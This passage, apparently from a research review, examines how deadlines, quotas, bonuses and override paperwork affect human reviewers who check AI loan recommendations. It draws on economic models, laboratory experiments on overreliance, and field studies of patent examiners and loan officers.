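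Short reviews can also add work to the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo model errors that escape review and come back as complaints or corrections. In one of their examples, handling a case by hand takes an hour, while reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour. But 15% of the drafts return, which raises the average to 51 minutes, a saving of 9 minutes per case. Even with that saving, cases wait longer than before unless the team is already busy about three-quarters of the time, because a few returned cases each take up hours. A bank that logs only the first review would record half an hour per case and miss the time spent on returned cases.

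All these averages assume that reviewers can keep up with incoming cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) shows that extra staff can help only a little if the workload keeps compounding. When it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which must accept whatever anyone submits. A bank has more control, since it can narrow its referral band or stop advertising a loan.

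### Pay for speed and paperwork for overrides

In the models so far, the reviewer cares about errors, though not always as much as the bank does. Pay can change that. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, examine jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. A bank can easily count closed files but can't easily see how carefully someone read them.

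Suppose a bank's reviewer divides effort between speed and care, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort. On a fixed wage, the reviewer loses nothing by putting as much effort into care as the bank asks. If the bank pays a bonus per file, the reviewer can earn more without getting more tired by shifting effort from care to speed, so care declines. A larger bonus makes this worse unless the bank can also reward care. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this argument to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff would respond strongly to a bonus.

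For example, a reviewer who works six productive hours and spends 6 minutes on each file closes 60 files and, at 50p each, earns a £30 bonus. At 3 minutes per file, the bonus is £60. If a six-minute review catches 90% of wrong recommendations, the signal detection model predicts that a three-minute review catches 65%. With 5% of recommendations wrong, the faster reviewer misses about 2.1 errors a day instead of 0.3. The reviewer sees the extra £30 that evening, but the missed errors may not be discovered for months, if at all.

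The result assumes that a reviewer who puts more effort into speed has less left for care. If the reviewer used to spend an hour a day chatting, a bonus could raise output without reducing accuracy. Fixed pay doesn't by itself make reviewers careful, since one who is indifferent to applicants can be both slow and careless. A bank can also measure care in part, for instance by planting files with known errors in the queue. The model therefore predicts the direction of a bonus's effect, but only field studies of quotas can show its size.

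Paperwork can bias a reviewer even without a bonus. Suppose an override requires a written justification that takes 10 minutes, a confirmation requires nothing, and the reviewer values avoiding a wrong decision at 30 minutes of their own time. If P is the probability that the software is wrong, an override is worthwhile only if 30P − 30(1 − P) exceeds 10. P therefore has to be above two-thirds, whereas anything above one-half would be enough without the paperwork.

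In the signal detection model, a form that takes 10 minutes to fill in raises the bar from 1.472/q to 1.819/q. The share of errors caught falls from 90% to 86% when reviewers have 100 seconds per case, and from 32% to 21% when they have 25 seconds. The form does more harm when time is short because hurried reviewers are rarely sure enough to think it worth filling in. A throughput target adds to the effect because reviewers could use those 10 minutes to get through several other files.

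Reviewers may also avoid overriding software because they fear blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra penalty for a mistake made against the software's advice. For a loan, let W be the loss from refusing someone who would have repaid, D the loss from approving someone who defaults, and Δ the extra penalty for a default if the software had recommended refusal. Without the penalty, the reviewer should approve if the probability of default is at most W/(W + D). The penalty lowers this limit to W/(W + D + Δ). If W is 1, D is 4 and Δ is 5, the limit drops from 20% to 10%. The reviewer then refuses applicants with a 15% risk of default, whom the bank would want to accept, even with plenty of time to read the file.

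McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the reviewer otherwise wants what the organisation wants. If reviewers tend to approve applicants they happen to like, discouraging overrides somewhat may improve decisions. The FDIC's caution about overrides reflects roughly this concern. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the software withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that the reviewer has no default to override. The reviewer then has to judge a borderline file without a starting point and, on the figures above, has little chance of doing that well within a 25-second limit.

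## Laboratory experiments on deadlines and AI advice

Laboratory researchers know the right answer to every case and set the time limit, so they can measure how often people follow wrong advice under different deadlines. In most of the experiments below, time pressure made people rely more on software advice that they saw before making up their minds. Results vary more when people judge the case before seeing the advice, and a short deadline then sometimes makes them follow it less.

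### A few more seconds per case

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass or fail a course. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with an AI model's prediction. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each.

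In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction to create an error that participants knew enough to spot. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Because the study had so few participants, the true gain from the 15 extra seconds could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

The researchers attribute the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or answer one sees. People start from the AI's answer and need time to move away from it.

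The signal detection model predicts a steeper decline than the experiment found. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. In the model, a reviewer who believes this and catches 67% of errors in 25 seconds catches only 34% in 10 seconds, whereas participants caught 48%. Participants may have looked at the most informative facts first and so learned more in the first 10 seconds than the model assumes.

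Extra time helped less in a second experiment, with 479 people. This time the AI had only seven of the ten facts that participants had. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per case. This group got 61.8% of the cases right where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. A group that saw the AI's predictions and had about 18 seconds for every case got 36.4% of those cases right. Another group also saw the predictions but had 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 seconds for the rest, and it got 37.5% right. Seeing a wrong prediction thus lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points even when people had as long as the unaided group, and the additional seven seconds or so raised it by about one point.

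Accuracy on these cases was higher, at 43.8%, in a group that had the same 25 seconds and was also told when the AI's confidence was low. Extra time apparently helped little unless people had a reason to use it. Across all cases, every group's accuracy was between 61% and 62%.

### Sick aliens and a 60-second timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, participants could infer low blood pressure from brain fog under one rule, and another rule prescribed tranquillisers for migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together. A puzzle could have two acceptable medicines, with the better one accounting for more symptoms. Participants earned one point for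 the best medicine, half a point for the other acceptable medicine, and nothing for a wrong one.

The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, and it always gave a short reason. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that a participant adopted. One group had no AI. A second saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, and a third had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. A fourth got a random mix of the three arrangements.

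Two on-screen clocks created the time pressure, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The 60-second clock turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers. Participants could continue past zero, so this clock resembled a throughput target more than a cut-off.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the clocks. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance. But behaviour carried over from one block to the next. People who began without the clocks took their time in the first block, but when the clocks were removed again in the third, they worked much as they had under pressure. Comparing the same person's timed and untimed blocks therefore understates the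 clocks' effect.

The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people either clocks or no clocks for a single 20-minute session.

| Group | Seconds per puzzle, without → with clocks | Average score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 76 → 54 | 73% → 73% | 50% → 44% |

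The rise in overreliance from 41% to 59% was statistically significant (p = 0.008). The increase among people who answered before seeing the AI's advice was smaller and less certain. Overreliance didn't rise in the mixed group, apparently because it was already high. Without time pressure, people relied more on up-front advice if they got it only some of the time.

Under time pressure, the average score in the advice-first group hardly changed, even though overreliance rose by 18 points. Only 40% of recommendations had a flaw, so the rise affected about 7 puzzles in 100, and half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point. The average score of people without advice fell by 15 points under the same pressure. At these speeds, a participant who saw the advice first would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without clocks and adopt fewer than three flawed recommendations, compared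 with 29 puzzles and about seven flawed recommendations with clocks. A manager who looked only at average accuracy could miss this increase and conclude that the AI had protected the hurried staff.

Participants also hurried more than they needed to, taking 41 seconds when the recommended time was 60. The session clock and a $3 prize for the best performer in each group may have contributed, but people given a time target can evidently work faster than it requires.

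People differed a lot in how much they relied on the AI, and those who overrelied on it in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten. Personality questionnaires did little to predict who would overrely. The half of participants who overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice, while the other half did not outscore both. This is partly true by definition, since rejecting bad advice raises the score. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by how much they overrelied in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten.

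*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, cites these experiments to suggest that showing advice first may be better when time is short, because people answered faster with similar accuracy. That makes sense if speed matters about as much as accuracy. A lender that pays for human review to catch wrong refusals should give more weight to the 59%.

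### When a deadline reduces reliance

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) limited either the time participants had to study a task or the time they had to weigh an AI's suggestion. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks. They gave a first answer on their own, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

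The effect of having less time to study the task varied by task, but people with less time to weigh the AI's suggestion were less likely to follow it. Anchoring may explain this too, since people stay close to whichever answer comes first, the AI's or their own. Suppose a reviewer has marked an application "approve" and then, with ten seconds left, sees that the software recommends refusal. The easiest thing is to leave the approval as it is.

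When an employer makes reviewers judge a case before they see the software's output, overreliance falls, but reviewers may also ignore a real warning. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found this trade-off in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, although they did not study deadlines. People were less likely to follow advice that contradicted a decision they had already made, which protected them from some wrong advice but also led them to reject more of the correct advice.

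Time pressure can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The verdict was wrong for half of the reviews. A correct answer earned 50 cents, but in one part of the experiment participants had to give it within 30 seconds to be paid.

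Participants took about 20 seconds per review in the timed part and 30 in the rest, so here too they hurried more than they had to. Under time pressure, those who saw a written explanation with each verdict became significantly worse both at correcting their own mistakes after good advice and at keeping their own right answers after bad advice. A chatbot wrote an explanation for whichever verdict the AI gave, so the wrong verdicts came with arguments too. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task without help, and participants had little knowledge of their own to judge the explanations by.

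### Looking at less of the image

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, designed a task to distinguish between people under pressure who misjudge evidence they have seen and those who never look at it, which can't be done from final answers alone. Participants uncovered parts of a luggage X-ray with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it each person had seen before deciding. Participants had 5 or 10 seconds per image, and in half of the trials they had a warning system that was right 85% of the time.

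In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey found that people doing a simulated medical search searched less of the image when they were under time pressure, and also when they had an automated aid. The aid was highly reliable and made up for the harm that time pressure did to people working alone, but people with the aid still did worse than the aid would have done without them. In the earlier example of the £900 debt, searching less would mean not opening the bank statement.

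Time pressure can improve results if the software is reliable enough. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice more often, and their results matched or beat the aid's.

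### Newer experiments, with faces and tumour cells

Experiments from 2025 and 2026, like earlier ones, found that hurried people give the software more weight. The newer results are less clear on whether hurried people also accept more of its errors.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw a facial recognition system's answer and then gave a final one, with no time limit on responding. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

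After 2 seconds of viewing, participants switched their answers in 17.7% of cases, compared with 14.8% after 10 seconds. Much of this difference probably arose because participants gave more wrong first answers after the shorter look, and so disagreed more often with an accurate system. With the system's help, the difference in accuracy nearly disappeared. Final accuracy was 77.6% after 2 seconds and 79.8% after 10.

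When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict lowered participants' accuracy by 44% from its initial level if they had viewed the faces for 2 seconds, and by 31% if they had viewed them for 10. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with easier faces, showed a similar pattern, but its effects were not statistically significant.

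*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, over half of them with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

The researchers measured how far each person's second estimate moved from their first towards the AI's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference. On average, the AI improved the estimates with and without the countdown.

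A sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for a common DNA test, so this threshold works rather like a credit cut-off. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often people whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold moved to the wrong side when given a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (7%) both with and without the countdown. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it looks much lower than the overreliance rates for the alien puzzles.

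The wrong estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure makes errors more severe. But each condition had only 19 such cases, and the errors varied widely in size, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Time pressure | When the advice appeared | Effect of the pressure |
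|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment | 10 seconds instead of 25 | With the case | Followed 52% of planted errors instead of 33% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Recommended 60 seconds | With the case | Followed 59% of flawed advice instead of 41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Less time to weigh the advice | After a first answer | Followed advice less often |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | After a first answer | Worse at telling good advice from bad, chiefly with written explanations |
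| Hua and colleagues | Faces visible for 2 seconds instead of 10 | After a first answer | Switched answers more often; no clear rise in accepted errors |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second countdown | With the case | Moved further towards the AI; accepted errors equally common |

Differences in when people received the advice and when they had to hurry explain much of the disagreement. Cao's participants hurried after they had chosen an answer, and they kept it. Hua's participants saw the faces only briefly but could consider the advice for as long as they liked, and they switched more often. Either result can occur in a bank. A reviewer who skims a file and then sees a firm recommendation is in the position of Hua's participants, while one who has read the file and must close it soon is more like Cao's.

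The software's accuracy determines whether following it does harm. Hua's participants would have scored 92.3% by accepting every verdict, about 13 points better than they did. In the alien puzzles, the AI alone would have scored 70%, and people who worked with it scored 73% to 79%, so their own reasoning improved the results, and more overreliance could erase that gain. Referred loans are probably more like the alien puzzles, because a bank refers the cases on which its software is least reliable.

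Very accurate software also makes overreliance hard to measure. Researchers can include only a few errors without making the system unrealistically bad, and a few errors per person give an imprecise estimate of how often people accept wrong advice. The two newest experiments found no clear increase in overreliance, but this is therefore weaker evidence than the increase in the alien puzzles, where 40% of the advice had a flaw.

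How much extra time helps depends on the task, because people can reject wrong advice only if they have some way to check it. Participants in the alien puzzles could prove the AI wrong by following the rules, if they had enough time. Extra time helps less when someone is judging whether a hotel review is fake, since rereading it may reveal nothing new.

### Too little time or too little reason to look

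Some of these results don't come from a shortage of time. Participants in the first alien experiment kept working at the same pace after the timers were gone, even though they could have slowed down. In the second experiment on student grades, people with 25 seconds used the time better when they knew the AI was unsure.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) varied how much the outcome seemed to matter in a diagnosis task. Among people with AI support, the high-stakes group took a little under half a standard deviation longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group, but trusted the AI about as much. Motivation can therefore lengthen a review even when the deadline doesn't change.

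In the low-stakes group, people who took longer to review were more likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI was wrong. There was no such link in the high-stakes group, perhaps because people there slowed down whether or not they had found anything worth checking.

Fines didn't reliably make people more careful either. In another part of Haduong and Smith's experiment, participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer on top of missing the bonus, but they spent no longer on each review than before. Their success in keeping a right answer against wrong advice fell by 6% when the advice had no explanation and by 8% when it had a written one. The fine may have made them less willing to trust their own judgement on a task they found hard. If so, a bank that penalises reviewers for mistakes could lead them to confirm the software's output more often, much as McLaughlin and Spiess's model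 of blame predicts.

### From paid volunteers to a credit department

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who spent about half an hour on an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. They had no manager, no backlog and no applicant who might complain. Everything they needed was on one screen, whereas a loan reviewer may have to open several documents or telephone an employer. A tight time limit could therefore do more harm in loan review than in the experimental puzzles.

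The AI advice in the experiments was also wrong much more often than the output of most working systems, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. People may therefore over-rely on AI more at work than in the laboratory, even without a deadline.

Experienced staff should do somewhat better than volunteers. Among the pathology professionals, each step up in experience (for example, from 5–10 years to 10–15) was associated with a 0.06 drop in the weight they gave the AI, the same amount by which the countdown raised it. Experience did not remove the countdown's effect, which appeared in the group even though most of its members were highly experienced.

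A countdown for each case is also an unusual kind of pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that in clinical practice the pressure usually comes from the number of cases. Rastogi's participants had to wait out the full time on every case, whereas a reviewer with a long queue can save time on easy files and use it on hard ones. This flexibility might protect the hard files, unless reviewers have a target to meet and are most tempted to cut those files short.

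For these reasons, a bank can take seriously the finding that time pressure increases overreliance, at least where reviewers see the recommendation before they read the file, but it shouldn't expect an 18-point rise among its own staff. The finding that hurried behaviour persists is harder to apply to a bank, because it was tested only across five-minute blocks. Those are too short to show whether reviewers who learn to rush during a busy December still rush in March.

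## Quotas, pay and workload: field studies of lenders and other offices

Field studies, which often last years, follow staff who have salaries, managers and monthly targets. Researchers can seldom randomly assign these staff to work faster or slower, so they must separate the effects of time or pay from other differences between the staff, the cases and the days. In many of the offices described below, staff judged the files without AI.

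### Fewer hours per patent application

The US patent office gives its examiners a set number of hours for each application, 19 on average, and cuts those hours by 10% to 15% with each promotion to a higher pay grade. Examiners at the top grade therefore get roughly half as much time as those at the lowest. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these cuts to study what happens when the same person has less time for the same work.

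An examiner looks for a reason to reject the application, such as an earlier invention that is too similar. The office presumes that applications are valid, so an examiner who finds no such reason in the time available has to grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman found that after promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. The data covered 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Examiners at grade GS-14 had a 29% higher grant rate than those at GS-7.

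This is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition for some people much as random assignment would. The office's rules set the cut in hours, so examiners don't choose it to suit their cases. The researchers compared each examiner's decisions before and after the cut, so lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners can't explain the result.

But experience also grows over a career and might explain the result. In Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014), a discussant of the research cited earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat showing that more experienced examiners grant more patents. Experience builds up gradually, whereas the hours drop at each promotion, so Frakes and Wasserman divided the time examiners spent in each grade into two-year bands and compared changes within a grade with changes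 between grades. They caution that separating the two effects is very difficult, especially in the lower grades, where examiners stay only briefly.

A promotion also brings higher pay and perhaps less supervision, and either could affect decisions. The additional patents are weak, which is a reason to think lack of time is to blame, because examiners who had simply become better at recognising good applications would probably not grant more poor ones.

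IPWatchdog also reports Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that doubling examination times would lower the office's grant rate by 19 percentage points. Doubling would return examiners in the top grade to roughly the hours of the lowest grade. It would give examiners in the lowest grade more time than the office gives anyone for the same work, so for them the estimate is an extrapolation.

### Month-end quotas at a mortgage lender

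A monthly quota puts staff under more pressure as the deadline approaches, so researchers can compare the same people early and late in the month. In *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers' decisions*, Tzioumis and Gee (2013) used daily output records from mortgage officers at an American bank that set a minimum monthly quota. Output rose greatly towards the end of each month, partly because officers processed applications faster and partly because they approved some marginal ones. Borrowers who got their mortgages on the last working day were more likely to fall behind on payments.

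Faster processing may be harmless, as when an officer finally calls an applicant about a missing payslip. Approving marginal applications is more serious, because the standard for getting a loan then depends on the date.

The results come from one bank, and its last-day borrowers may have differed from its other borrowers. People short of cash have a reason to close late in the month, because they then pay less interest upfront, and they may also be more likely to default.

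Defaults can also rise at the end of the month because of pressure on someone outside the lender. In *Product Sales Incentive Spillovers to the Lending Market*, Jansen, Pierce and colleagues (2022) studied loans to car buyers with poor credit at more than 3,500 dealerships. New-car loans made at the end of the month had high default rates, which the researchers trace to bonuses that manufacturers paid dealers for reaching monthly sales targets. The shorter processing times and marginal approvals that Tzioumis and Gee found are therefore better evidence of hurried review than the later defaults.

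### When month-end pressure may help applicants

In *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026) examined confidential records that American mortgage lenders file with the government, mainly from 2018 to 2022. Applications arrived steadily through the month, but about half of mortgages closed in the final week.

Lenders approved a smaller share of Black applicants than of white applicants, and this gap narrowed during the month. In the raw figures, it fell from about 15 percentage points in the first seven days to about 8 on the last day. After adjustment for factors such as credit score, debts, location and lender, it fell from 2.4 points in the first week to zero in the last week. The adjustment also covered the recommendation of the lender's automated underwriting software, so the 2.4 points are a gap between applicants whom the software rated alike.

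Giacoletti and colleagues attribute much of the change to loan officers, who help applicants through the process while an underwriter checks whether they qualify. Officers typically earn commission on the volume of loans, and many must also reach a monthly minimum, which one sample contract sets at three loans or $600,000. In a national survey, Black borrowers were more likely to need paperwork refiled, a property valuation revised or a credit error corrected. An officer who needs one more loan before the month ends has a reason to do this extra work.

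Differences between officers and between lenders support this explanation. The gap narrowed by up to one percentage point more for officers whose lending had been in the bottom half at their firm the month before, and by about one point more at lenders where poor performers were more likely to leave.

Part of the narrowing could come simply from the increase in loans. Suppose a lender approves 100 of 160 Black applicants and 700 of 840 white applicants, or 62.5% and 83.3%. If it then makes 30% more loans to each group and refuses the same number of people in each, the rates become 68.4% and 86.7%. The gap falls from 20.8 points to 18.2, although each group's share of the loans stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because Black borrowers' share of loans was 5% to 7% higher, in relative terms, in the last week than in the first.

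Borrowers' preferences don't explain much of it either. Closing at the end of the month instead of the beginning saves a typical borrower about $460 in upfront interest, but this saving did not affect Black borrowers' closing dates more than other borrowers'. Even when the researchers assumed that unmeasured differences between borrowers mattered a lot, 1.3 of the 2.4 points remained.

A harder problem is that the records give the date a loan closed, not the date the lender approved it. Suppose loans that need extra paperwork tend to close in the last week of the month, while refusals are spread evenly through it. If Black applicants need that paperwork more often, the gap will look wide early in the month and narrow at the end, even if the same people get loans. Loans to Black applicants were more likely to be the last ones an officer closed in a month, which fits this explanation. The study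 is therefore better evidence that officers finish difficult files under pressure than that the pressure turned refusals into approvals.

The additional approvals don't appear to have been careless. In most of the tests, loans to Black borrowers performed better relative to loans to white borrowers when they came from the last week of the month than when they came from earlier. This is compatible with the higher delinquency that Tzioumis and Gee found, because they compared all of one bank's loans by date, while Giacoletti and colleagues measured changes in the gap between Black and white borrowers.

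An earlier version of the research, *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, attributed the pattern to quotas leaving officers less room for subjective judgement near the deadline, which would suppress prejudice. The 2026 version puts more weight on the effort officers make to complete a loan. A bank would need to know which explanation is right before using deadlines to make its reviewers fairer, because a deadline that suppresses prejudice could also suppress useful judgement.

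### Paying for volume or for repayment

In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied more than 130 loan officers and about 30,000 applications at a bank that moved some officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Volume pay raised the origination rate by 31%, loan size by 15% and the default rate by 28%. For the same number of applications, the higher origination and default rates would together produce about 68% more loans in default. Loans made at the end of the month were more likely to perform poorly. Because the bank did not choose the officers at random, some of the difference may have come from the officers or their customers.

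Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, avoided this problem by assigning pay schemes at random. They recruited loan officers, typically with ten years' experience, from Indian banks to assess real small-business loan applications from a few years earlier. In each session, an officer judged six files. Four borrowers had repaid, one had defaulted, and the bank had refused the sixth applicant. Sessions lasted about an hour, or ten minutes per file, but officers could finish early or late.

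Under the baseline scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower had repaid, nothing for approving one that had defaulted, and 10 rupees for refusing an application. Volume pay rewarded every approval, whether or not the borrower had repaid the loan. Performance pay rewarded good approvals and penalised bad ones more strongly than the baseline did.

Volume pay raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points from a baseline of 71%. It also led officers to rate applicants' risk about 0.16 standard deviations more favourably, although the ratings did not affect their pay. This matters for audits that rely on reviewers' written assessments, which may shift along with the decisions they are meant to justify.

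Officers on volume pay did not read significantly less of each file, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop. This result does not necessarily contradict Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that rewarding measured output draws effort away from care. Every session had six files, so officers could earn more by approving more of them but not by working faster. The experiment therefore can't show what effect a bonus for each completed file would have.

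Performance pay made officers more careful. They opened 0.4 more sections of a file when reading was free (the average was about 5) and about one more when each extra section cost 3 rupees (the average was 4). They were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later defaulted, while their overall approval rate fell only slightly. Profit per loan rose by roughly $150 to $175, on a typical loan of about $6,400.

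The extra reading disappeared when Cole and colleagues delayed the payment by three months. That is a serious limitation for a real bank, which has to wait to find out whether a borrower repays. More than 90% of the defaults in these loans happened within five months, so even a prompt bonus for quality would involve a longer delay than the experiment did.

Random assignment makes the differences between the pay schemes credible, but their size in an ordinary job is less certain. The officers in the experiment dealt with no customers and could not lose their jobs over a bad decision. They also had no other duties, so the experiment could not show some of the ways that staff respond to a bonus. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) describes a bank whose bonuses rewarded volume and penalised poor performance. Officers there who were at risk of losing their bonus looked for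 more new customers and monitored existing borrowers more closely. Both responses may protect a bonus sooner than more careful reading of new applications would.

### People who can adjust a machine's decision

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, studied companies that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. The companies used an outside firm's software to score their customers. The researchers gave half the companies, chosen at random, a slider to adjust the software's score, while the other half continued without it.

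According to Sutherland's (2021) summary in *Technology is changing lending*, companies with the slider departed from the recommended credit limits, and afterwards their customers' late payments fell more and their sales orders were larger. The benefit was greatest for privately owned customers without social media accounts, about whom the software probably had little information.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that people can improve on a model's output. But a supplier knows its customers from repeated dealings and loses money if they don't pay, while a bank employee with two minutes for a stranger's file has neither that knowledge nor that financial interest. The experiment also did not vary how much time people had, so it shows what discretion can achieve in favourable conditions.

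An employer's instructions to reviewers also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. A bank could give the same instruction at almost no cost, but it would also have to give officers time to follow it.

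*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on complex and risky ones, which is a concern for banks that refer difficult cases to people. However, the experiment compared software with human underwriters working alone, and people who check the software's output might do better.

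### A Chinese lender's loan officers and their AI

The loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender are the closest match to the car-loan reviewer in the first example. The lender's AI recommends whether to approve each application and on what terms. An officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. They compared each loan's profit with an estimate of what the loan would have earned on the AI's terms.

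These officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. This is less surprising given that the company used officers because the AI was refusing too many applicants for the company to grow. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover likely losses. The officers' decisions earned slightly more than the AI's terms on 52% of loans, but a few large losses made their average return lower by about 0.5% of the loan amount.

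A large screen in the meeting room showed the officers' progress on approvals in real time. When an officer had fewer approvals than colleagues, the profit they added relative to the AI was lower by about 0.7% of the loan amount. It was lower by about 0.6% in the last working hour on Fridays, when officers may have been trying to reach a weekly target, and by 0.2% in the busiest hours of the day.

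The link with falling behind colleagues is the most reliable of these results. When the researchers considered all the factors together, the Friday result became marginal and the busy-hour result was no longer statistically significant. Busy hours overlapped with the half hour before dinner, another period when officers did worse, so the researchers could not easily separate the effects of workload and tiredness.

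In July 2024 the company began to give equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and their default rate when judging their performance. The Friday effect was then no longer significant, but falling behind colleagues did as much harm as before. Officers also began to do worse in busy hours and before dinner, neither of which had made a significant difference earlier in the year. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new policy made decisions more mentally demanding. Rewarding quality may therefore make reviewers try harder without giving them the time they need to decide well.

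The policy changed for everyone at once, so something else that changed in the second half of 2024 could be responsible. An officer may also fall behind because their files are unusually difficult, and difficult files could lower profits even if pressure had no effect. No one can observe what the loans would have earned on the AI's terms, so the researchers assumed that borrowers would have drawn and repaid a similar proportion of the amount the AI recommended. They also had no data on applicants the officers refused, so they could not count good loans that the company missed.

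### Putting the company's interests first

Reviewers with plenty of time may still leave a biased recommendation in place if they don't see correcting it as their job. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. The participants received recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one the researchers had programmed to be fair.

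Participants were equally likely to follow both AIs. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, because participants' own biases still influenced those decisions. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the AI.

Participants may have followed both kinds of AI equally often because they gave little weight to either. EU Policy Lab (2024), an earlier account from the Commission unit that ran the study, reported that they had largely ignored the AI's advice. If so, the human check failed mainly because people relied on their own preferences, not because they trusted the AI too much.

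Discrimination is also hard to recognise in a single file. A recommendation to refuse one woman may look reasonable, and the bias may become visible only when someone compares hundreds of men and women with similar finances. This may partly explain why the participants treated the two systems equally. The decisions didn't affect real applicants, and the main comparison concerned the fairness of the advice, not deadlines. The interviews suggest that employers' priorities affect review, but they can't show whether these priorities matter more or less than time.

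### Which findings apply to reviewers of AI output

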